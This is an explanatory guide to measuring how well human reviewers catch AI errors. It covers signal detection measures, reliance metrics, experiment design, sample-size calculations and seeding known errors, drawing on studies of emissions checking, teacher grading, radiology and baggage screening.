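A change in the criterion, c, can also go unnoticed when accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some people worked alone, and others had help from an AI. When the AI recommended an answer, it was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations had a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than people who worked alone, so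 they needed less evidence to say a theme was present. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their criterion did not differ.

A negative c means different things in these two studies. Chen and colleagues treat rejecting a recommendation as the positive response, so a lower c means more readiness to reject. Benk and Miller treat seeing a theme as the positive response, so a lower c means more readiness to say a theme is present, whatever the AI recommended. Comparing values of c across studies therefore requires checking which response each study treats as positive.

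The formulas also fail when a checker catches everything or raises no false alarms, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of catches or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people recognise AI teammates. The adjusted rates depend on the number of cases, so very high values of d′ from short tests are unreliable. For example, a clerk who catches 20 errors out of 20 has an adjusted catch rate of 97.6%, and one who catches 200 out of 200 has 99.8%. If their false alarm rates are equal, the second clerk's d′ is about 0.8 higher, although neither missed an error.

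### Answers before and after advice

To find out whether people judge the AI's advice or simply accept it, researchers often ask them to answer alone, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked this way.

The person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible sequences. Only four show how the person responded to the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes these four, following a scheme by Max Schemmer and colleagues. The counts below are from an invented experiment with 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

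| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What the person did | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Took good advice | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected good advice | 80 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resisted bad advice | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Followed bad advice | 20 |

Schemmer and colleagues turn the counts into two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of good advice that people take when their first answer was wrong, here 120 of 200, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is the share of bad advice that people resist when their first answer was right, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Someone who took all the good advice and resisted all the bad advice in these cases would score 100% on both.

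On the other 720 questions, the person and the AI gave the same answer from the start. Suppose both were right on 600 and both were wrong on 120. If someone says yes, sees that the AI also says yes, and sticks with yes, she may be relying on the AI or on her own judgement, and her final answer is the same either way. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave these cases out.

Relative self-reliance leaves out cases where the AI's wrong answer matches the person's wrong first answer. That makes sense for measuring reliance, but not for measuring how many errors people catch. Of the AI's 200 wrong answers in this experiment, 80 contradicted a right first answer and 120 matched a wrong one. People rejected 60 of the 80, so their relative self-reliance was 75%. If they left all 120 matching answers alone, they caught only 60 of the 200 errors, or 30%. How often people and an AI system make the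 same errors has to be measured separately.

The word "over-reliance" can refer to either calculation. People ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 140 of 200 cases (70%), but they abandoned a right answer for it in 20 of 80 (25%). Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used the broader definition and ten used the narrower one. Two studies with identical results could therefore report very different amounts of over-reliance.

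Each ratio is also misleading on its own. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. People mostly stuck with their first answer. They kept it in 80% of cases where they were right and the AI wrongly disagreed, but when the AI disagreed and was right, they took its answer in only 34% of cases. The 80% figure alone would suggest that they were checking the AI's answers carefully.

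People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when they should have and 20% of the time when they shouldn't have. The signal detection formula gives a d′ of only about 0.4 for those rates. Berger and colleagues built their own signal detection model of the data and concluded that people relied on the AI too little and could not tell its good advice from its bad well enough.

### How the denominator governs the result

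In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded answers before and after advice in two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players. In one type of round, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. The paper reports under-reliance of 3.9% and over-reliance of 1.7%.

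Both percentages are low partly because of the denominators the researchers used. The 3.9% represents about 39 failures to accept the AI's correct answer, out of 998 questions. On 820 of these questions, the team was unsure of its first answer or had none, so it had little reason to reject the AI's. On the 178 questions where the team was confidently wrong, it failed to switch 16.9% of the time.

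Failures were most common when one AI teammate agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one. The team kept its wrong answer in 20 of these 31 cases (64.5%). About half of all the failures came from these cases, which made up 3% of the questions.

The 1.7% over-reliance rate is about 11 switches to a wrong answer out of 666 questions the team first answered correctly. Under the paper's formula, each of those questions should have at least one wrong AI answer. But the two AI systems agreed with each other on 421 of them, and both disagreed with the team on only 62. So on at least 359 questions, both systems gave the team's correct answer, and there was no wrong advice to resist. Without those questions, the rate would be about 4%.

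On the 62 questions where neither AI system agreed with the team, the team gave up its right answer eight times (12.9%). With so few cases, the true rate could be much higher or lower. Still, 12.9% is more relevant than 1.7% to an organisation that wants to know whether its experts will keep their right answers when an AI contradicts them.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong answers

People can lose right answers by following an AI too often or too rarely, or by following it about as often as they should but on the wrong questions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures these losses separately. It defines a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person takes the AI's answer. In the invented experiment with 1,000 questions, people did so in 140 of 280 disagreements, or 50%.

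Guo and colleagues compare people's actual score with three other scores. The table shows their method applied to the invented experiment, with one point for each right answer.

| Who decides | Right answers |
|---|---|
| An ideal decision-maker, free to follow either answer on each question (the benchmark) | 880 |
| An ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI in exactly 140 disagreements | 820 |
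| Whichever is better overall, always the AI or always the person (the baseline) | 800 |
| The actual people with advice | 780 |

The ideal decision-maker sees both answers and all the information about the case. For simplicity, the example assumes this is always enough to work out who is right. The benchmark therefore counts as correct the 600 questions that both answered correctly and all 280 disagreements. If the ideal decision-maker can follow the AI only 140 times, it does so in 140 of the 200 disagreements where the AI is right and gets the other 60 wrong.

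Those 60 answers are the reliance loss, which comes only from following the AI too rarely. The ideal decision-maker would follow it in 71% of disagreements. The real people lost another 40 answers, the discrimination loss, because they followed the AI on some questions where it was wrong and ignored it on some where it was right. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline. The gap here is 80 answers, so the reliance loss is 0.75 and the discrimination loss is 0.5. In this example, encouraging people to trust the AI more could recover more answers than teaching them to spot its mistakes.

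Guo and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. People in that experiment answered multiple-choice questions from the admission test for American law schools, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers had not improved their results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people over-rely on it. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this harmed their results very little. Following it on the wrong questions did far more harm, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have done little good.

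The size of the discrimination loss depends on how well anyone could have done. In their main calculation, Guo and colleagues assume that the best choice on each question can be known from the available information. This can set the benchmark too high and make people look worse than they are. They repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusions.

The method can also show that an experiment was unsuitable for testing checkers. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study of fake hotel reviews in which the AI was much better than people. As a result, the benchmark was barely higher than the score from always following the AI, so even an ideal checker could hardly have improved on that score.

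Neither loss includes questions that the person and the AI both get wrong. Even the ideal decision-maker gets all 120 of these questions wrong in the example, because it has to choose between the two answers it receives. A team can therefore have both a low discrimination loss and a low catch rate.

### How serious the errors are and how long they last

Guo and colleagues' scores can be amounts of money or harm as well as counts of right answers, and an office can weight its catch rate in the same way. Suppose 450 of the system's 500 errors would each cost the lender €20, and the other 50 would each cost €5,000. The clerk catches 285 of the €20 errors and 15 of the €5,000 errors. Her unweighted catch rate is 60%, but the errors she caught would have cost €80,700 out of a possible €259,000, so her severity-weighted catch rate is 31%.

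The office should report both rates because the weighted rate depends on so few errors. If she had caught five more of the expensive errors, her weighted rate would have risen by about 10 points and her plain rate by only 1.

Severity can also change whether review is worthwhile. If the errors that review corrects would each do harm A on average, and those it introduces each do harm B, the break-even condition becomes:

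p·d·r·A > (1 − p)·f·B

The original clerk corrects 270 errors and introduces 285. If each error she corrects would have cost €500 and each one she introduces costs €100, she prevents €135,000 of losses and causes €28,500. Her review is useful even though there are more wrong figures after it than before. If the costs were reversed, her review would do much more damage than it appears from the count alone.

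The harm an error does often depends on how long it goes unnoticed. Suppose the clerk catches 210 of the 500 errors on the day the system makes them, another 60 within a week and the last 30 within a month. Her catch rate is 42% after a day, 54% after a week and 60% after a month. If the loan desk uses the forms the next morning, only the 42% rate matters, because she catches the other errors after the forms have been used or not at all.

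The average time she takes to catch an error is a poor substitute for these figures, because it leaves out the 200 errors she never catches. If she stopped looking for the 30 errors that take her longest to catch, her average time would improve but her catch rate would fall to 54%. Some errors may still be uncaught when the audit ends. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive at the end of a study, can include them as "not caught so far".

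Checkers can also be slow to notice that a whole system is unreliable. In another type of round in Gor and colleagues' tournaments, AI teammates could answer without asking the humans, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. They muted too late in 73% of cases, too early in 18% and at the best moment in 9%. Gor and colleagues identified the best moment using the AI's later answers, which teams could not have known when deciding. Eight of the nine teams still scored more points than they would have without muting.

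An office can measure the damage from a late correction by counting the decisions the error affects before someone fixes it. If a system miscalculates a monthly benefit and a caseworker notices after six months, she has caught one error, but the claimant has already received six wrong payments.

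## Design a controlled experiment

A catch rate of 60% doesn't show why the clerk missed the other errors. They may have been too hard for anyone to find, or she may have missed them only because the AI's plausible figure was already on the screen. A controlled experiment can distinguish between these explanations, as the 1999 flight task did for its computer aid.

### Which groups to compare

The most complete design compares people working alone, people working with the AI, and the AI's outputs scored without human input. The table shows invented results for 1,000 cases.

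| | Right on the 100 cases the AI got wrong | Right on the 900 cases the AI got right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| People alone | 80 | 810 | 890 |
| People with the AI | 55 | 873 | 928 |

People with the AI did best overall and corrected 55 of its 100 errors. But people who never saw its answers got 80 of those 100 cases right, so the wrong answers misled some people who would otherwise have been right. A researcher could not have known this without the people-alone group. The AI-alone row takes no extra work, and it shows whether review removes more errors than it adds.

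People in an office often know things the AI does not, and an experiment that withholds this knowledge understates what they add. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI lacked, or both. On average, the contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

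### When people see the advice, and who sees it

Showing participants the AI's answer at once resembles the clerk's normal work, but the researcher then has to estimate from other people's results whether a participant would have been right alone. Asking for a first answer before showing the advice removes the need for that estimate. However, participants will then have studied the case and committed to an answer before they see the advice, so they may catch errors they would normally approve. Some offices ask for a first answer for this reason. Asking for a first answer suits a study of how people weigh advice, while showing the advice at once suits an estimate of the catch rate in an office where clerks see it immediately.

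The researcher also has to choose between testing the same people in every condition and using different people for each. Testing the same people cancels out differences between individuals, such as how careful they are, so the study needs fewer participants. But what people learn in one condition affects how they do in the next. Someone who has seen where the AI tends to go wrong may do better alone afterwards, or may remember the cases. Half the participants should therefore start with the AI and half without it, and the two rounds should use different cases or be several weeks apart. Using different people for each condition avoids these problems but requires a larger sample.

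Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) used both approaches in *AI adoption by human experts*. They asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to diagnose and treat written cases of urinary tract infection, before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. The signal was equally accurate for all physicians, but some saw it labelled as an AI prediction and others as the result of a dipstick, a common urine test. The researchers compared each physician's second decision with the first. Each physician saw only one label, because anyone who saw both could have guessed the experiment's purpose.

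### What the AI gets wrong, and how often

Real AI outputs contain the errors that checkers will meet at work, but the researcher has to find those errors first and cannot choose them. Many researchers therefore write the outputs themselves and present them as the AI's, a method known as Wizard of Oz, so that they can choose the type and location of each error. But invented errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Beck and colleagues reduced this risk by copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on the same emissions tables in an earlier study. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, had ChatGPT-4o grade their school exercises and checked that its mistakes resembled the ones they had written.

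The hardest trade-off between realism and cost is deciding what share of outputs should be wrong. If 2% are wrong, someone who checks ten outputs has an 82% chance of seeing no errors, and the researcher then learns nothing about her catch rate. Making half the outputs wrong gives her about five errors to find in the same time, but if every output is wrong, the researcher can't measure false alarms. People who keep finding errors also become suspicious and may reject more outputs, whether right or wrong, so both the catch rate and the false alarm rate can end up higher than they would be at work. If the budget allows, a second group should see errors at the realistic rate, so that the researcher can measure how much the higher rate changes the results.

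### Order, pay and instructions

People get tired during a long task, and they also get better at it. If everyone sees the hard errors last, the researcher cannot tell whether people missed them because the errors were hard or because the people were tired. Showing the cases in a different random order to each person balances these effects on average, and saving the order lets the researcher check how performance changes over time. The tool that Beck and colleagues used shuffled the tables but did not save the order, so they could not do that check.

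A flat fee rewards speed, because a participant who approves everything gets paid sooner. A bonus for accuracy should encourage care, but if 98% of outputs are right, approving everything already earns nearly the full bonus. The bonus should reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does in the real work, so if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless rejection, the deduction for it should be ten times as large. But the bonus may also make participants more careful than office staff on a fixed salary.

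Instructions, including warnings about the AI's mistakes, can also change the result. Participants who are told nothing have to guess how accurate the AI is. Those who know its true accuracy can judge how much checking is sensible, but few employees have that information. The question "Is this correct?" encourages doubt more than a button marked "Approve" does, so the experiment should use the same on-screen wording that checkers will see in practice.

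### 2,784 people checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues' experiment combined scripted errors, immediate advice and different people in each condition. They showed participants tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly from an AI. For example, participants saw a company's 2020 "Scope 3" emissions given as 533 and were asked whether that was correct. Scope 3 covers emissions from a company's supply chain and the use of its products, but not from its own operations or the electricity it buys. Experts had already established the right figures in two rounds of work.

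The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for online studies, and paid them £1.95 each. After some instructions and two examples, everyone checked the same ten tables, which took about nine minutes. The researchers used the first three tables only to give participants an impression of the AI. They took their results from the other seven, four of which had wrong figures.

Three random choices produced eight groups:

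- For half the participants the AI's first three figures were all right, and for half they were all wrong.
- Half had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and half only had to reject it.
- Half could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%, and half had no bonus to win.

The researchers combined these choices in every possible way, so each of the three comparisons included all 2,784 people, with roughly half on each side. Three separate experiments with the same precision would have needed about three times as many people.

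Participants caught 82% of errors where the figure had a wrong digit and about 77% where it came from the wrong cell of the table and so belonged to another year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules of the task, which appeared in the instructions and at the bottom of every screen. The overall catch rate depends heavily on the mix of errors. At these rates, participants would catch 77% of errors if nine in ten were wrong digits and the rest broke a rule, but 36% if the proportions were reversed.

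They also had trouble with one correct figure, for the phone company BlackBerry. Recognising it as correct required knowing that a company can calculate its electricity emissions from either the average for the local grid or the particular supply it has contracted to buy. Only 21% accepted the figure, so the false alarm rate for that table was 79%.

#### What changed the results

Participants who had to type in the correct value let more errors through but also rejected fewer figures that were right. In signal detection terms, this looks like a higher threshold for rejecting a figure, with little change in the ability to tell right from wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge the figures while another supplies the corrections.

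The effect on accuracy is less clear. In the 2025 preprint, participants who had to supply a correction judged 68% of figures correctly, and the others 66%. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in a model that also accounted for people's age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time on the task. The abstract of the version that Beck and colleagues published in *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026 reports fewer corrections and more accepted errors, but no gain in accuracy. The safest assumption is that accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy here also depends on the researchers' choice of four wrong figures and three right ones.

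Whether the first three figures were right or wrong made no meaningful difference to how people checked the other seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI or judged each figure separately. Participants who missed the early errors also had no reason to become suspicious. The result does not rule out an effect after a month of working with a very good or very bad system.

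The bonus made no meaningful difference either. For someone with an average chance of winning, it was worth an expected 7.5 pence, about 4% of the basic pay. A larger bonus, or one that was easier to win, might have worked, although no bonus can help people who do not understand the rules. Beck and colleagues cite earlier experiments on paying for performance with conflicting results.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 participants answered six questions about AI and automation. More sceptical respondents caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the AI enthusiasts.

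This does not mean an office should hire sceptics. Nobody can assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways that the model did not include. Readiness to reject also improves accuracy when more than half of the figures are wrong, as they were in this experiment. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors and rejects 35% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 65% and rejects 30%. With the experiment's four wrong and three correct figures, the sceptic judges 71% correctly and the enthusiast 67%. If only 2% of figures were wrong, the enthusiast would judge 70% correctly and the sceptic 65%.

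The time people spent on a table did not indicate whether they had caught an error. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones, and the average was 55 seconds whether their own judgement was right or wrong. In the model, though, people who took longer over the whole task missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms.

Since every group saw the AI's figures, the experiment cannot show whether people made mistakes because a table was difficult or because the suggestion misled them. Perhaps 31% of people would have applied the rules correctly without help, or perhaps 60% would have and the wrong figure misled about half of them. Beck and colleagues say that a group without suggestions would have been valuable. They also note that the task may have been too short to show fatigue, and that experts may behave differently from online workers.

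### The same wrong mark with two labels

Goulas and colleagues tested a narrower question, whether people correct a mistake less readily when they believe an AI made it. They gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work in their own subject, marked 5 out of 10. A random half believed a colleague had given the mark, and the other half believed an automated grading system had. The researchers had chosen the mark themselves, and it was always wrong.

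They also randomised the direction of the error. Some teachers saw work with four of five answers right, which deserved 8, so the mark of 5 was too harsh. Others saw work with one answer right, which deserved 2, so the 5 was too lenient. A checklist showed every teacher which answers were right and which were wrong. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 in place was three points out.

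| | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Mark too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI ended up further from the fair mark. The difference was 0.20 points (14%) before adjusting for the teachers' background, subject and county, and 0.30 points (the 22% in the paper's abstract) after. The adjusted difference has a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.50 points, so the effect could be small or fairly large.

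When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the interval (−0.63 to 0.41) is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A separate test that combined both halves of the experiment did find that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error. Under either label, teachers ended up further from the fair mark when the original was too lenient than when it was too harsh, and this difference was larger than any the label produced.

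The checklist made the right mark easy to work out, so the experiment mostly measures teachers' willingness to overrule a grader. Teachers who have to find the mistakes themselves, when they are tired and have many scripts left to mark, might defer to an AI more or less than these teachers did.

The averages in the table can't be used to calculate a catch rate. An average distance of 1.5 points could mean that half the teachers corrected the mark completely and half left it alone, or that everyone gave 6.5 when the fair mark was 8. The experiment also has no false alarm rate, because no teacher saw a correct AI mark. Teachers who defer to an AI's harsh marks might also be more willing to leave its correct marks alone. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) registers a follow-up with both good and bad AI advice, which could test this.

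The explanation for the result is less well supported than the result itself. Teachers rated the grader on qualities such as ability and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks, and suggest that teachers deferred to the AI because they thought it competent. But they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI graders in both halves of the experiment, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. And because teachers gave these ratings after marking the work, those who had left the mark unchanged may have rated the grader as competent to justify their decision.

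Registering a plan in advance can help keep researchers from choosing an analysis that suits the results. In their public entry, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned to study 600 teachers in two groups and measure how close their marks were to the first grader's. The entry does not mention harsh and lenient errors, and the field for the smallest detectable effect is blank. The final experiment was more than twice as large and measured distance from the fair mark. These changes improved the design, but the difference between harsh and lenient marks deserves somewhat less weight than if the researchers had predicted it in the entry.

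### How many errors the experiment needs

The precision of a catch rate depends on the number of wrong outputs people check, and the right ones do not count towards it. If d is the expected catch rate and e is the acceptable margin of error, the number of independent errors needed for a 95% confidence interval is:

n = 1.96² × d(1 − d) / e²

Measuring a catch rate of 80% to within 5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 errors. If 2% of outputs are wrong, people have to check about 12,300 outputs to encounter that many errors.

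Comparing catch rates between two groups takes more errors than estimating the rate in one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, a researcher needs about 290 independent errors in each group.

#### Several errors per reviewer

When the same person checks several errors, the results are not independent. A careless reviewer may miss most of her 20 errors, and those 20 results provide less information about reviewers in general than one result from each of 20 people. Statisticians measure the similarity among one person's results with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between people. If the intraclass correlation is 0.1 and the average catch rate is 80%, individual reviewers' true catch rates typically differ from the average by about 13 percentage points.

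The required number of errors rises by a factor called the design effect. If each reviewer checks m errors and the intraclass correlation is ρ, then:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the study needs about 713 errors instead of 246. The table shows how many errors other arrangements need, assuming the same 80% catch rate and 5-point margin.

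| Errors per reviewer | Design effect | Errors needed | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 246 | 246 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 344 | 69 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 713 | 36 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 1,451 | 30 |

Going from 20 to 50 errors per reviewer doubles the total work but reduces the number of reviewers needed by only six. With fewer than 25 reviewers, the margin of error would stay above 5 points however many errors each person checked, because the result would depend too much on who happened to take part. Beck and colleagues estimated a design effect of 1.25 from earlier data on the same kind of task and concluded that they needed at least 2,750 people.

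#### Reviewers and errors are both samples

The numbers in the table apply when each reviewer checks different errors. Experimenters usually give every reviewer the same errors, which makes reviewers easier to compare but adds uncertainty, because another set of errors might have been easier or harder to catch.

Having every reviewer check the same errors can make the estimate much less precise. Suppose the typical difference in difficulty between errors is 20 percentage points, and 36 reviewers each check 20 errors. The margin of error is about 5 points if all the errors are different, but about 10 if everyone checks the same 20, even though the reviewers do the same amount of work. To get back to 5 points with a shared set, the researcher could use 72 reviewers and 97 errors.

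Beck and colleagues had 2,784 reviewers but only four wrong figures among the seven that counted. Catch rates of 82%, 77%, 77% and 31%, which roughly match the pattern they found, average 67%. With that many reviewers, chance differences in who took part would move the average by less than a percentage point. But if the four figures were a random sample of AI errors, the 95% interval for errors in general would run from about 29% to beyond 100%, and adding participants would not narrow it. The researchers did not choose the figures at random, so even that interval gives only a sense of scale. Goulas and colleagues similarly had 1,339 teachers but only four exercises, one in each of four subjects.

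Radiology researchers face the same problem when several doctors read the same scans, and they use what they call multi-reader, multi-case analysis. One common version is a regression model for the chance that a given reviewer catches a given error:

log-odds of a catch = baseline + effect of the condition + reviewer's skill + ease of the error

Log-odds rescale a percentage so that the model's terms can be added together. The model treats the reviewers and errors in the study as samples from larger populations. It estimates how much reviewers vary in skill and errors vary in difficulty, and includes both in the uncertainty of the result. An analysis that leaves out the variation in difficulty can support claims only about the particular errors in the study.

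A small set of errors affects comparisons between conditions less than it affects the catch rate itself. If everyone checks the same figures, a hard-to-catch error lowers the catch rate in both groups and largely cancels out of the difference. It does not cancel if the condition matters more for some errors than for others. For example, having to type in a correction may discourage people more when the right value is difficult to find. The model can allow for this by letting the effect of the condition vary across errors and reviewers, but estimating that variation with any confidence requires dozens of errors.

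## Plant known errors in the work

To measure a catch rate in ordinary work, an office has to find the errors its checkers missed, which are mixed in with many more correct approvals. In the lender's batch of 10,000 figures, the clerk approved 9,035, of which 200 were wrong. An auditor who rechecked 450 of the approved figures would find about ten of those errors.

The lender can avoid this search by planting errors itself. Suppose a supervisor changes 50 correct figures to wrong ones before the clerk sees them, and the clerk rejects 30. Her catch rate on the planted errors is 60%. The supervisor already knows there were 50, so nobody has to audit the clerk's approvals to calculate the rate. With only 50 planted errors, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

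The 60% measures how well she catches planted errors. It applies to the AI system's own errors only if the planted ones resemble them, appear about as often, and give her no clue that they were planted.

### How to plant errors without doing harm

The best seeds are copies of errors the system has made. A log of past corrections is the easiest source, but it contains only errors that somebody noticed, so seeds from it will probably be too easy to catch. The office should add errors that were found later through random audits or complaints. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) used both kinds in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, when they slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer into the normal work of an American hospital's screening service. Some showed cancers that screening had found. Others were taken one to two years before the diagnosis, and a radiologist had called them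 normal although the cancer was visible in hindsight.

Seeds should also match real errors in type and difficulty. Beck and colleagues' participants caught wrong digits far more often than broken rules, so an office that plants only wrong digits will overestimate how well its checkers catch errors. The office can test the match by giving a mixture of seeds and real errors to people who have seen neither, and comparing how many of each they catch.

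Planted errors that look unusual are not always easy to spot. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes an experiment in which researchers put a picture of a gorilla into a stack of chest scans. Only 4 of 24 radiologists reported it, because they were looking for small white nodules and the gorilla was big and black. Nobody could estimate from that result how many nodules the radiologists would miss.

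The checker must not be able to tell a planted error from an ordinary output, so planted errors need to arrive in the same queue and format, with believable details. Evans and colleagues gave their planted cases fictitious names, identification numbers and records, and no radiologist reported recognising one. They also planted 50 normal images, which let them measure the false alarm rate.

Planted errors have to be removed before anyone acts on them. The lender's software could hide the correct figure from the clerk and restore it as soon as she makes her decision, whatever it is. Someone should then confirm that every planted error is gone before the forms reach the loan desk. Even an error she catches can cause trouble, for example if a colleague phones the borrower about a discrepancy that does not exist. Evans and colleagues kept the planted cases out of official reports, and any radiologist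 who tried to file a final abnormal report on one was then told it was a test. An office that cannot guarantee removal should plant errors in a copy of the work instead.

A seed can do harm even if the office removes it in time, because a clerk who finds it may overlook a real error on the same form. Similarly, radiologists who find one nodule sometimes miss a second, partly because they stop searching too soon. Reviewing every seeded form a second time would reduce the risk of missing real errors.

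Staff can know that the office plants errors without knowing which errors are planted. The 14 radiologists gave written consent, and the hospital's ethics board approved the study. An office should explain in advance whether managers will use the results to judge individuals. Afterwards it should show checkers which planted errors they caught and missed, and let them dispute any that were defensible answers. People who know about the planted errors may check more carefully, so the catch rate may fall if the office stops planting them.

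### Threat images at airports and gold questions in data labelling

Many airports already plant fake threats in routine baggage screening. Their threat image projection systems add a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the item, the system reveals that it was not real. The planted items are threats rather than wrong AI outputs, but the catch rate is measured the same way. Under EU rules, screeners whose catch rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work.

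Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of projected threats. They then asked 51 screeners there to rate how realistic 600 of the images looked. After adjusting for the overrepresentation of missed images in their sample, they estimated that 34% of projected threats looked unrealistic. In some images, the item seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no attacker would hide it, as with a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it in a bag.

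Unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would catch. The system works better for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected threats also tend to do well on a certification test. Airports can prepare complete pictures in advance and discard the unconvincing ones, but only where screeners cannot see the actual bag. A lender could do this more easily, since the clerk sees only documents.

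Companies that pay people to label data often hide gold questions, which are items with known answers, among the ordinary ones. A labeller who gets too many wrong may lose access to the job. A standard gold question measures how well people answer by themselves. To measure whether they catch an AI system's mistakes, the company has to show them a wrong suggested label with the question. It also has to replace gold questions regularly, because labellers can learn to recognise them or share the answers.

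### Estimating how many errors remain

Seeds can also help estimate how many natural errors the work contains. Harlan Mills, a software engineer at IBM, proposed planting bugs in a program and counting how many of them the testers find along with the program's own bugs. If testers find the same share of both:

natural errors = natural errors found × seeds planted / seeds found

Suppose testers find 40 of 50 seeds and 20 natural errors. They found 80% of the seeds, so they should also have found about 80% of the natural errors. The program therefore had about 25 natural errors (20 × 50 / 40), of which about five remain. The ten seeds the testers missed also remain and have to be removed.

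The estimate is too low if the seeds were easier to find than the natural errors. If the testers caught only 40% of the natural errors, the program had 50 of them and 30 remain. Even if the seeds were just as hard to find, the estimate is uncertain because of chance. Finding 40 of 50 seeds is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 67% to 89%, so the program could have had between 22 and 30 natural errors.

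The method also works for the clerk. She caught 30 of 50 seeds and 300 of the system's own errors, which implies that the system made 500. But someone has to confirm that those 300 were real errors, because she rejected 965 of the system's figures in all. An office that treated every rejection as a real error would estimate about 1,600 errors.

### Why frequent seeds flatter the checker

Planting more errors makes the measured catch rate more precise, but it can also inflate that rate, because people are better at finding things that turn up often. Psychologists call the higher miss rate for rare targets the low-prevalence effect.

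Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people with no training in screening missed targets more often when targets were rare. The participants looked for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated some of the difficulty of reading X-rays. In one condition half the pictures contained a tool, and in another only 1% did, or 2% according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The second condition needed 2,000 pictures to include just 20 to 40 tools. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate was four times as high when tools were rare.

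False alarms became less common at the same time, so in signal detection terms people had raised their threshold for reporting a tool. Some misses in experiments like this may be slips by people used to pressing the same button. A clerk who has approved 200 figures in a row could make the same slip.

Evans and colleagues found the effect among experts. They spread their planted cases over nine months, so that the share of images with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers, or 30%. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 images, half of which showed cancer, in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. A hospital that relied on the single session would have believed its radiologists caught 88% of these cancers, when they caught 70% in normal work.

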